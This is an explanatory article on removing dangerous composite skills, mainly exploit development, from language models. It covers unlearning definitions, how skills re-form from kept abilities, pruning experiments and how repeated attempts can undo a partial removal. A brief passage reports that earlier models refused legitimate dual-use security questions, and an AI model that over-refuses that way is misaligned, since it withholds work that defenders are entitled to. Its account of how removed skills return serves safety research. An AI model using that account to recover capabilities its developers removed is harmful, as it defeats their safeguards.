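# Removing a composite skill from a language model while keeping the abilities it is built from

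## What is a composite skill, and what would count as removing it?

A composite skill is the ability to do a task that requires several more general abilities used together. Translating a contract, for example, requires knowing two languages and some law. Researchers who work on the safety of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, worry about dangerous composite skills, such as writing malware or turning a software flaw into a working attack. The general abilities that make up such a skill are called its component abilities, and they are mostly ones people want a model to have, such as programming, step-by-step reasoning and knowledge of how computers work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states, "Systems that write functional code also help create malware."

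It is natural to want to remove a model's ability to write attacks while keeping its ability to program. Whether anyone can do this depends partly on how neural networks store what they learn, which is an empirical question, and partly on how we define "remove". Researchers use the word in at least two senses, and a method can succeed completely in one sense while failing in the other.

### How a language model comes by its abilities

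A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build it in stages. During pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and after each wrong prediction a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake slightly less likely. After weeks or months, this produces a base model with broad knowledge. The base model learns to program without separate instruction because its training text contains a lot of code and discussion of code.

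The developer then post-trains the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a reward makes the behaviour behind good outputs more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Training with automatic checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers also train models to write a reasoning trace, which is text that breaks a problem into steps before the final answer. The model is rewarded for a program that passes its tests, whatever the program is for, so in principle it can become much better at sustained trial and error with code without training on any security exercises.

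Models seem to learn facts and skills in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked two Cohere models 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. They then estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Among the 500 most influential documents, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never found the answers to the mathematical questions there, even when those answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, they found documents that worked through the same kind of problem with other numbers, often in formulae or code, and each of these documents contributed only a little.

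The tasks were two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, which are very different from attacking a web browser, and the sample covered only part of the pretraining data. Still, the result suggests why a skill is harder to delete than a fact. Someone removing a fact can hope to find the documents that state it, but a skill may rest on thousands of documents, most of them about something else, that each show a bit of method.

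Exploit development, like most composite skills, also requires factual knowledge. Skill-specific knowledge includes the facts, techniques and habits that a skill needs beyond its component abilities. The habits may matter more than the facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports a pilot study in which models received short written passages along with their problems. Passages with plans, ways of splitting up a problem and ways of checking it produced larger gains than passages with definitions, formulas and theorems. If that carries over to security work, deleting only the facts would leave the more useful knowledge in place.

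### Exploit development, in outline

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could be abused, and an exploit is a working program that abuses it. To write an exploit, a person or model reads the code closely enough to follow what it does with unusual input, finds a place where it goes wrong, and reasons about what the computer's memory contains at that moment. The next steps are to write a program that takes advantage of the flaw, run it, and fix it when it fails.

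Nearly all the skills needed to exploit a software flaw are used in ordinary programming. Every programmer reads, writes and tests code, and looks for flaws, at least in their own. Reasoning about memory is more specialised, but people who build operating systems, browsers or car software do it daily, and most intensely after a crash. The remaining step for an attacker is to turn a crash into control of the program, despite the defences its makers have added.

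Security researchers can separately measure how far a model gets between triggering a flaw and taking full control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that splits exploit development into 16 abilities on five levels and checks each one automatically. It uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but far fewer got any further. Only Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, often reached the top level, taking full control in 21 of the 41 cases. The only other model on the scoreboard to take full control did so in 2 cases, with proprietary supporting software.

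Exploiting a flaw takes more ability than showing that it exists. That extra ability could come from knowledge specific to exploitation, or from being better at the component skills, such as sustaining longer chains of reasoning, making fewer mistakes and persisting in debugging. The scores are consistent with either explanation. If the second is right, there may be little separate dangerous skill to remove.

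### Removal defined by data

Unlearning, in the broad sense, means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or skills. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field uses the word far too freely and should keep it for data. Their definition starts from a training set $D$ and a forget set $F$, the exact part of $D$ whose influence should go. Everything else is $R = D \setminus F$. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield slightly different models; write $\Theta_R \sim \mathrm{Train}(R)$ for a model that someone trains from the start on $R$ alone, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for the distribution of models that could result. If $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, then unlearning is exact when

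$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

Almost nobody can achieve this with a large model, so most work settles for an approximate version,

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some measure of difference, in weights or in behaviour, and $\tau$ is the difference one will tolerate. In both versions the standard is the retrained reference model, the one that never had $F$.

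The definition covers more than the text of the forget set. Yoon and colleagues use the term derived capability for a competence that plausibly comes from training on $F$ and extends beyond the examples in it. Their main case is a model whose developer trained it, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. The data still influences this model if it is better at mathematics in general than the retrained reference would be, even if it refuses to discuss those particular problems and so appears to have forgotten them.

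A forget set is usually only a sample of what one wants to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call unlearning, and reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the sample represents. In its example, two circles and a star are withdrawn from a dataset of shapes. Untraining aims to match a model retrained on the remaining data, which still gets circles right because many other circles remain, but fails on the star because few other stars do. Removing the whole behaviour would require matching a model trained without any circles or stars, that is, on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$, where $D$ is the training data and $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example of the behaviour in it.

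$S^{\text{full}}$ is hard to specify for a composite skill. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition applies only where a well-defined subset of the data exists, and that a general capability such as detecting edges in images may have none. Exploit development looks like a mixed case. Some documents are plainly about it, but the skill may also draw on documents that are not, such as a manual for a debugger, a bug report about a crash or a lecture on memory management.

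### Removal defined by ability

Someone worried about cyberattacks wants a model that cannot do the task, and cares about the training data only as a means to that end. In an early official statement of this aim, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that ideally the model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when people try to extract it, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a little further training. WMDP, the best-known benchmark in the area, also focuses on what the model can do, since it scores answers to questions about hazardous subjects and does not compare the model with a retrained reference.

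Suppose a developer deletes every document about exploits and retrains the model. The remaining data still contains operating-systems textbooks, millions of repaired bugs with explanations of what was wrong, and long discussions of memory errors. If a model can learn to write exploits from this data, the retrained reference model will still write them. An unlearning method that matches the reference model perfectly would then fully meet the data-defined standard without removing anything a security officer cares about. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should be able to give any answer that the remaining data supports. It is plausible that a model could learn to write exploits this way, since *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* traces that model's security skills to general training in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

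*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs, some of them apparently from Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

The two meanings also differ when the data to be removed has improved an ability worth keeping. Suppose training on the exploit documents had made a coding assistant better at debugging memory errors. Its maker would want to keep that improvement, but the data-defined standard requires removing it to the extent that the retrained reference lacks it. A method that deliberately keeps the improvement may be useful, but it is not unlearning by Yoon and colleagues' definition.

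Whether a composite skill has been removed while its components remain is therefore a question about what the model is able to do. The retrained reference model is still useful for measurement. If it can do the dangerous task, the rest of the data was enough to produce that ability, and deleting $F$ will not help, however it is done. Retraining is usually too expensive for the largest models, so researchers have to use smaller models or an earlier checkpoint instead.

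### Three tests

To say that a model cannot do a task is to make a claim about every possible prompt, and no one can try them all. Three tests together make the claim specific enough to check.

1. The composite task fails.
2. The component abilities hold.
3. The skill does not return when the model reasons at length or receives relevant material.

Removing a composite skill requires making the model unable to do the task, and refusal can look much like inability. A model that refuses every security question scores as low as one that has lost the knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues cite work in which paraphrases or other languages recovered supposedly forgotten content. A single low score is also weak evidence because, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) observes, a benchmark samples one facet of a capability and does not define it. A model could become less accurate on multiple-choice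 security questions and still write exploits as well as before.

Collateral loss, the drop in wanted abilities that comes with removing an unwanted one, should be worst close to the removed skill, so whether the components seem intact depends heavily on which abilities are tested. A model that has lost exploit development may do as well as ever on history and school mathematics, but this is little evidence that it kept the component abilities. The informative tests in a retain set, which represents the abilities that should be kept, are those of neighbouring abilities such as diagnosing a crash, reviewing code for unsafe handling of memory or writing low-level software.

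The test for whether a removed skill returns is the one that a composite skill makes hardest, and the usual evaluations often omit it. A composite skill can return through recomposition, in which the model does the removed task again by combining component abilities it kept. It might do this through its own reasoning or with help from its context, meaning the prompt, attached documents, search results and tool output it can read while answering. Bogen and colleagues note that a user can use the prompt to restore what unlearning removed, and that multiple-choice tests such as WMDP do not allow for the open-ended reasoning this would involve.

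Further training can also bring a skill back, which matters most when anyone can download the weights. A capable model that never had the skill could also learn it with a little training, so relearning suggests incomplete removal only if the edited model recovers the skill faster than the retrained reference learns it.

### Where the skill ends

All three tests assume that someone has decided which tasks belong to the composite skill and which to its components, since the training data doesn't determine this. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget how to help with bombs, which requires choosing whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry.

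The choice is awkward in security because defenders need so much of the skill. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview sorts requests into three groups. Developing computer worms is "prohibited use", which is almost never benign. Exploit development is "high risk dual use", which is sometimes benign, and finding vulnerabilities is "dual use", which is often benign. On its generally available models, Anthropic lets everyone review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own software, but its filters may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. Vetted professionals can apply for fewer restrictions, but only organisations can join the tier that allows authorised exploit development.

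Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI treats malware analysis as routine work for vetted defenders and offers a more specialised model to penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, because they may have to prove that a flaw is exploitable. The Next Web reported that by August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders general-purpose models without the usual system-level cyber guardrails, for jobs that include finding vulnerabilities, and had a separate model trained to develop chains of exploits. Restrictions that are too broad can also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that earlier models had refused some of OpenAI's security partners' questions that had both defensive and offensive uses.

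Rules of this kind can depend on who is asking, but a change to the weights removes the skill for penetration testers and criminals alike. To keep the skill available to people it trusts, the developer would have to keep a second, unedited model.

Even a well-chosen line between what to remove and what to keep doesn't account for what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues argue that knowing how to make a toxic molecule is "not a property of the model in isolation", because it depends on the user's knowledge too. A model that fails the composite task on its own may still supply the one step that a skilled person lacks. Someone with most of a recipe may need one harmless-looking detail about a single reaction. Similarly, an experienced attacker who is stuck on one step may need only an explanation of why a program crashes where it does, which any good programming assistant should be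 able to give. For this reason Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X".

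## Why might a model rebuild a skill from the parts it keeps?

A model that has lost a composite skill still has the component abilities, and it may be able to recombine them. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that this limits what unlearning can do for safety even when the unlearning works. A developer might remove knowledge of a particular chemical synthesis or of how to attack computers, and the model might then reconstruct the ability from harmless knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. In their software example, a model works out exploits from basic programming concepts.

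### The recombination argument

Unlike a single fact, a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge interacting, often across subjects. A developer could therefore delete every piece that looks dangerous and still leave enough harmless ones to produce the capability. A model that loses one method may also find another. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that no longer knows one chemical synthesis might work out how to make a harmful substance from different starting materials.

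They support this with reasoning, not their own experiment. The experiments they cite show a different problem, in which supposedly unlearned knowledge resurfaces after a little fine-tuning or under an unusual prompt. In those cases, the editing had probably hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights, and a better method might remove it. Recomposition would be a problem even for a perfect method, because it uses only what the developer meant to keep.

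The argument that a model can rebuild a skill from its parts has limits, because having the parts does not guarantee having the whole skill. Nearly every useful model can program and reason, yet most of the models in the ExploitBench test could trigger software flaws but not use them to take control. How much the argument matters depends on how hard it is for a model to get from the parts to the composite skill, which researchers can measure.

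### What a removal can aim at

A composite skill can be split into component abilities, skill-specific knowledge, and practice in combining them. In contract translation, the knowledge includes the standard wording of an indemnity clause, and the practice involves tasks like keeping a defined term consistent over forty pages. In exploit development, the knowledge includes known techniques for getting past a program's defences, and the practice involves continuing to work on a half-finished attempt after many failed runs.

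The component abilities have to stay, so the natural target is skill-specific knowledge, which a developer can remove by collecting documents about it into a forget set. Practice in combining abilities is harder to withhold. A developer can leave exploit tasks out of reinforcement learning, but any long programming task still gives the model practice in keeping to a plan, passing results from one step to the next and recovering from errors, and a good coding assistant needs that practice. Whether a removal lasts therefore depends on whether the model can regenerate the missing knowledge and whether practice at harmless combinations carries over to the dangerous one.

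Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, offer a mathematical model of how skills build on one another. They built it to explain why larger language models gain some abilities abruptly, not to study removal, but one can read their conditions backwards. In their account, a language model learns small units called concepts from texts, an idea they adapt from earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, and skills come in levels. The language model acquires a skill $s^{(l+1)}$ at level $l+1$ when

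1. it has learned all $\sigma_{l+1}$ prerequisite skills at level $l$, and
2. it has learned at least one concept associated with $s^{(l+1)}$.

Prerequisites correspond roughly to component abilities and concepts to skill-specific knowledge. A further condition covers combining. Two skills $s_1$ and $s_2$ at the same level have a link if the language model has the prerequisites of both and if the training data connect them through at least $\eta_l$ distinct pairs of concepts,

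$$s_1 - r_1 - r_2 - s_2,$$

where $r_1$ is a concept belonging to $s_1$, $r_2$ is a concept belonging to $s_2$, and at least one text contains both. Links are also transitive. If the data link $s_1$ to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$, the language model can combine $s_1$ with $s_3$ even if no text has shown them together. It can do a task that needs a whole set of skills when a path joins every pair of them.

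These conditions for gaining a skill make removing one look very hard. Once the prerequisites are in place, a single surviving concept is enough for the model to gain the skill. If 200 concepts belonged to exploit development and a filter caught 99% of them, two would remain and the second condition would still hold. Cutting links is no easier. A developer could delete every text in which reasoning about memory appears beside attack planning, but the two would still be connected indirectly if both had links to debugging, which the developer wants to keep. The number of links grows with the training data, and past a threshold most skills belong to one large connected group.

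Nayak and Varshney assume transitivity, however, and do not test it. The experiments below suggest that real networks combine skills much less freely.

### Having the parts without the practice

The clearest case of recomposition comes from networks far smaller than a language model. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, trained recurrent neural networks, which process a signal step by step, on simple tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network received a direction, held it in memory through a delay and responded towards it. In two others, it responded without a delay, towards the direction in one and away from it in the other. The new task required the network to hold the direction through a delay and then respond away from it, so it had met each phase before, but not in that order.

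Shan and colleagues' design has one part that infers which phase a task is in and another that holds a separate set of weights for each phase. They froze the weights that did the computing and let only the inferring part adapt. The system reached about 83% accuracy within about 40 trials. Networks trained on the same earlier tasks by other methods reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials, although all their weights could change.

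Someone trying to remove this last task beforehand could have deleted only the order of its phases. But the designers had built the separation between phases into the network. The comparison networks were trained on the same phases and benefited much less from them, so how a network stores the parts of a skill must matter too.

Language models have no such built-in separation, but they can still know all the parts and fail to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 25 functions with meaningless names such as func_16. Each function changed a string of characters, for instance by removing the vowels. The model first learned each function separately, until it could predict the output from the name alone. It then had reinforcement learning on either single functions or nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)),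 with a reward for the right final answer. The tests used functions that this second stage had left out.

Practice on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and was close to zero on chains of three or more. Practice on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Without practice on pairs, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. That error disappeared with practice on pairs, and most of the remaining mistakes were slips in a single function. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies a similar difficulty when a model has only the examples in its prompt, since it has to recognise that the task combines skills and match each skill to the right step.

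Other groups have also found that models can learn component skills without being able to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after training on them separately, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations carried over poorly to sequences of them. On the hardest tasks, which require combining results from several branches, the score of a model that was almost perfect on single operations fell quickly to near zero as the problems grew. Training on whole sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.

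*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the situation of a developer who withholds practice. Kong and colleagues used 24 string functions from the same family and 10 routing patterns, which set which earlier result goes into which later step. All the functions appeared in supervised fine-tuning on three-step problems. The researchers then left 8 of the 24, and every problem that contained any of them, out of reinforcement learning. The model did consistently worse on problems that needed the missing functions. Putting the eight back inside combinations recovered much of the loss, but putting them back as isolated exercises did not help much with longer chains. Withholding and then restoring one routing pattern gave a similar result, and simple combinations restored it better than complicated ones.

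They conclude that knowledge of the parts is "necessary but not sufficient". In a separate comparison, the starting model solved 4.8% of unfamiliar four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions and routing patterns raised that to 14.8%, while the same amount of training on three-step combinations, from the same starting model, raised it to 42.6%.

Kong and colleagues also left four functions out of the supervised stage and included them only in reinforcement learning. After both stages, this model's accuracy was 96% on familiar three-step combinations and 36% on unfamiliar ones. A model that had seen every function from the beginning reached 98% and 55%. Leaving functions out of early training can therefore do lasting harm that a test on familiar tasks would hardly detect.

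These results are mildly encouraging for a developer who leaves exploit tasks out of training, because withholding practice at a combination weakens it. But the experiments withheld parts while a model was learning, rather than deleting them from a model that could already use them. String functions are also much easier to separate than the parts of a real security task.

### Does the practice carry over?

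A general-purpose model gets a lot of practice combining skills, though not in the forbidden combinations. Yuan and colleagues tested whether such practice transfers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They taught a model the basics of Countdown and the string functions, then gave it reinforcement learning on string functions only, including nested pairs. The model solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with about 17% without that reinforcement learning, although it had never trained on Countdown puzzles that long. A version that had practised nesting but had not learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

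So combining skills seems to be partly a skill itself, which a model can learn on one kind of material and use on another. This is probably the best experimental support for the worry Barez and colleagues raised. A developer who trains a model on long, harmless software tasks may be giving it the practice in combining skills that it would need to develop exploits, provided it has the other component skills.

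The transfer also extends to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains mathematical problems so that the answer to one enters the next. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of chains of three after training on chains of two, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. However, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle new arrangements of subtasks but stayed unreliable on some arrangements, even when the number of steps was the same.

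Researchers disagree about where the ability to combine skills comes from. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. When its supervised examples included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's performance on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had the individual skills. They note that this is in tension with the string-function result. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) also report that models learn the ability from supervised examples, and that reinforcement learning maintains it but does not extend it to deeper combinations.

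A condition from Kong and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useful step only if the model already takes that step some of the time, and takes it more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. If $p$ is the probability that an attempt contains the step, and $\Delta$ is how much more often attempts with it succeed than attempts without it, the push towards it is proportional to

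$$p(1-p)\Delta,$$

which is zero when $p = 0$. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes solved already. The model that started with three to five parts may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything.

The disagreement matters less for removal than it might seem. Even if a model needs some examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can help, a frontier model has seen plenty in the worked solutions and debugging sessions in its training text. Ma and Anand found that a handful was enough, as long as the problems couldn't be solved without combining skills.

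Reinforcement learning can produce procedures that were not in the earlier training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar so they could check each of its steps against the rules. The pretraining data contained only single-step rewrites, and the reward during reinforcement learning depended on the final symbol and the format of the answer. Well into reinforcement learning, the model began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut, and it later reused these shortcuts in other problems. The main result held up when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. Deleting the documents that explain a technique may therefore not prevent a model from learning it if later training rewards results that call for it.

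### What repeated attempts can do

The gains in these language-model experiments came from further training. A model in use normally has fixed weights, so it can't improve through more training, but it can try again when something fails. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much retrying helps. It assumes that a task has five steps, that all five must succeed, and that the steps and attempts are independent of one another.

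| Situation | Calculation | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 95% each | $0.95^5$ | 77% |
| One step cut to 20% | $0.95^4 \times 0.2$ | 16% |
| The same, with five checkable attempts at the cut step | $0.95^4 \times (1-0.8^5)$ | 55% |
| The same, with fourteen checkable attempts | $0.95^4 \times (1-0.8^{14})$ | 78% |
| One step cut to 1%, with five checkable attempts | $0.95^4 \times (1-0.99^5)$ | 4% |

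Cutting a model's success rate on one step to 20% looks like a successful removal if the test allows a single attempt. But if the model gets five attempts at that step and can tell which of them worked, it recovers most of its original success rate, and with fourteen it recovers all of it. A cut to 1% is much harder to undo, since the model would need about 300 attempts. A one-attempt test barely distinguishes the two cuts, because the whole task fails most of the time in both cases.

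Even if the model can check only the finished product and not the damaged step itself, five complete attempts with a 16% chance of success each give it a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Checks along the way become more valuable when the removal has damaged several steps. If three of the five steps are cut to a 20% success rate, five checkable attempts at each of those three give a 27% chance of overall success, while five complete attempts checked only at the end give less than 4%. So it may be better to damage several steps than one, especially where the intermediate results reveal little about whether a step worked.

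Getting better at the other steps also helps the model complete the whole task. If its success rate on each of those steps rises from 95% to 99%, five attempts at the cut step bring its success rate on the whole task to 65% instead of 55%. The developer who made the cut is usually also working to improve those other abilities.

How far can one trust the assumption that the steps are independent? For the undamaged task it makes little difference. He and colleagues prove a bound that does without it. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single steps in training-like conditions, the probability of failing the whole task is at most

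$$C_T\,\epsilon,$$

where $C_T$ is a coverage factor that grows when a long task leads to situations that were rare in the single-step training. At best it equals the number of steps, $T$. Five steps with a 5% error rate then fail at most 25% of the time, so the whole succeeds at least 75% of the time, close to the 77% in the table. With poor coverage the guarantee weakens, and if the long task leads to situations that never came up in the single-step training, even perfect scores on the single steps do not rule out failure. This fits the models that had mastered the operations and still could not do the sequences.

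The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful, because a model that has the wrong idea about a step may keep it. Before reinforcement learning, Abdulsalam and colleagues let their model try each problem up to 1,024 times. In the easiest group, it solved half of the problems within 64 tries and 62.5% within 1,024. If every try had an independent and equal chance of success on every problem, the model would have solved nearly all of them within 1,024. Evidently it had a reasonable chance on some problems and almost none on others. It solved none in the two hardest groups, partly because a limit on answer length ruled out the plain step-by-step solution. The table therefore probably overstates what repeated attempts can achieve, especially where the removed knowledge left no partial idea behind.

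### When a missing part stays missing

Retrying works only if the model sometimes produces the missing part and can identify a good attempt. If either condition fails, the lack of that part can block the whole skill.

Some parts, such as a password, are nearly impossible to guess. General knowledge of programming isn't enough to work out what func_16 does, so a model that had never learned it, and could neither read its definition nor run it, would have to choose among countless possibilities. Many techniques, however, follow from how a system works, so a model that understands the system has a fair chance of working them out. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a model can actually deduce removed facts this way.

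In other cases the model can propose answers but has no way to check them. If it writes five versions of a chemical procedure, the text doesn't show which would work in a laboratory, so having five versions doesn't improve its chance of picking a good one. A user with a laboratory could test them, which is one more reason to consider what the user can contribute.

Software rarely gives this sort of protection. If the model can run the target program, it can see whether the program crashes, inspect the memory, try a change within seconds, and test whether the finished exploit works. Some intermediate steps give poor feedback, and a remote system that the model cannot copy is harder to experiment on. Even so, removing knowledge from a model that can run code probably does less to prevent exploit development than to prevent a skill whose results only a laboratory can confirm.

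## Are skills stored in separate parts of the network?

To remove a composite skill from a trained model without harming its component abilities, a developer needs to find a set of weights that the composite skill depends on and the component abilities do not. Deleting such weights for exploit development would leave programming intact, but if exploit development relies entirely on the weights used for programming, any deletion large enough to stop it will damage programming too.

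Researchers who try to remove a skill usually prune neurons. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into a single number, its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the signal that goes to the next layer. Pruning a neuron means setting its weights to zero so that it adds nothing.

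Let $U_S$ be the neurons whose loss would hurt the composite skill, and $U_C$ the neurons whose loss would hurt its components. The ones a developer can safely prune are

$$U_S \setminus U_C,$$

the neurons that matter to the composite skill and to nothing worth keeping. For two unrelated skills, such as school mathematics and Hindi, any overlap is an accident of training. A composite skill has to overlap with its components because it uses them. So for exploit development the question is what remains in $U_S$ once the developer has set aside everything that programming needs, and whether the skill fails without it.

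### A skill that networks learn only through its parts

It is hard to say exactly what the parts of a real skill are, so Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, invented a task whose parts they could specify. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few are control bits, each of which switches on one subtask, and the rest are task bits. Subtask $i$ has its own set $I_i$ of positions among the task bits, and no two subtasks share a position. The network has to say whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even, which is called their parity. If several control bits are on, it must give the parity of all the relevant positions together. With $A$ for the set of subtasks switched on, the right answer is

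$$y = \bigoplus_{j \,\in\, \bigcup_{i \in A} I_i} x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the bit at position $j$ and $\oplus$ means adding and keeping only whether the total is odd. Examples with one control bit on are atomic, and those with several are composite.

The main experiment had four subtasks, each with four positions out of 64, so the composite task required the parity of 16 bits. Parity is hard to learn by gradual adjustment because even a network that tracks 15 of the 16 bits does no better than chance. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

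Of 40 small networks whose training included the four atomic tasks, 27 learned the composite task, most within 200 million examples. None of the 40 trained only on composite examples had learned it after 2 billion. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the four small parities in their first layer and combine the results in the second, so that the composite task becomes a parity of four bits. Networks with only one layer of neurons, which can't combine results this way, learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening them to match the two-layer networks in size did not help. The single-layer networks still did better than networks that saw only composite examples, so combining layer by layer can't be the only benefit of broad training.

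The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a model with only one narrow skill. If the explanation is right, removing the composite task while keeping the four atomic ones would also leave a network that could easily relearn the composite. The atomic skills that made it learnable in the first place would remain, so the network would need to learn only a four-bit parity. It is uncertain how far this applies to real skills. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars, for example, do not need training on a broad body of text.

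### Tangled neurons in a small network

The same task, now with six subtasks in two families, allowed a direct test of whether skills are stored separately. The first family consisted of subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their composite, and the second of subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their composite. The families shared no task bits, so the network could use separate neurons for each. The aim was to remove the second composite task while keeping the first.

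Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much its deletion changed the network's error on the task they wanted to keep:

$$s_g = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta^*_g),y)\big]\Big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_N$ is the set of examples of that task, $L$ measures the error, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\theta^*_g$ is the same weights without neuron $g$. They then pruned neurons in order of score, starting with the lowest.

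Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted task, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it even after fairly heavy pruning. That is too little training to learn the task from nothing, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived. Even when a network was pruned as heavily as possible without losing the wanted task, the same brief training could often recover part of the unwanted one. Some neurons had high scores for subtasks in both families. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. The two tasks could be separated cleanly in a few networks but not in others, although all of them had learned both.

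A different kind of training sorted the neurons out. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted task alone and added a penalty on the size of the weights, known as a group lasso:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

The square root is the overall size of one neuron's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that size is penalized. This penalty tends to shrink some neurons' weights to zero and concentrate the useful computation in the other neurons, whereas an ordinary penalty on squared weights would shrink all of them a little. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could prune much more, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

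So entangled skills can be separated, at least in a network this small. But the developer has to specify which skills to keep, and all others decay. This suits a model meant for one job. For a general-purpose assistant, the developer would have to represent every wanted ability in the training data, and any they left out could be lost along with the dangerous skill.

Michaud and colleagues also tried pruning a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to keep its skill at Python code. They removed the neurons and the channels of the signal between layers that seemed to matter least for Python, then trained the pruned model on Python again. For comparison, they removed parts at random. Targeted pruning gave better results at first, but the advantage disappeared with more training. In one pair of runs, the targeted model matched the original's error of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps, when the randomly pruned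 model's error was 1.301. They conclude that the model does not seem to have "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their scoring could find.

This result is partly due to how the parts were scored. Deleting every part in turn would have taken too long in a model of this size, so the paper estimated the effect of each deletion from the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a very small change in the weights. The estimates correlated well with the true effects for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for the channels between layers (0.05), so even the careful method chose channels almost at random. The paper also did not test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, which is the more important question for removal.

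### Pruning the neurons that are busiest on code

An earlier experiment on language models aimed at removal directly. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to take away the ability to write code and leave everything else. Their method, selective pruning, rests on the observation that most neurons have an activation near zero most of the time, and it treats a neuron as important to a body of text if its activation there is often far from zero. The version they relied on most takes the average size of the activation,

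$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D} |z_n(d)|,$$

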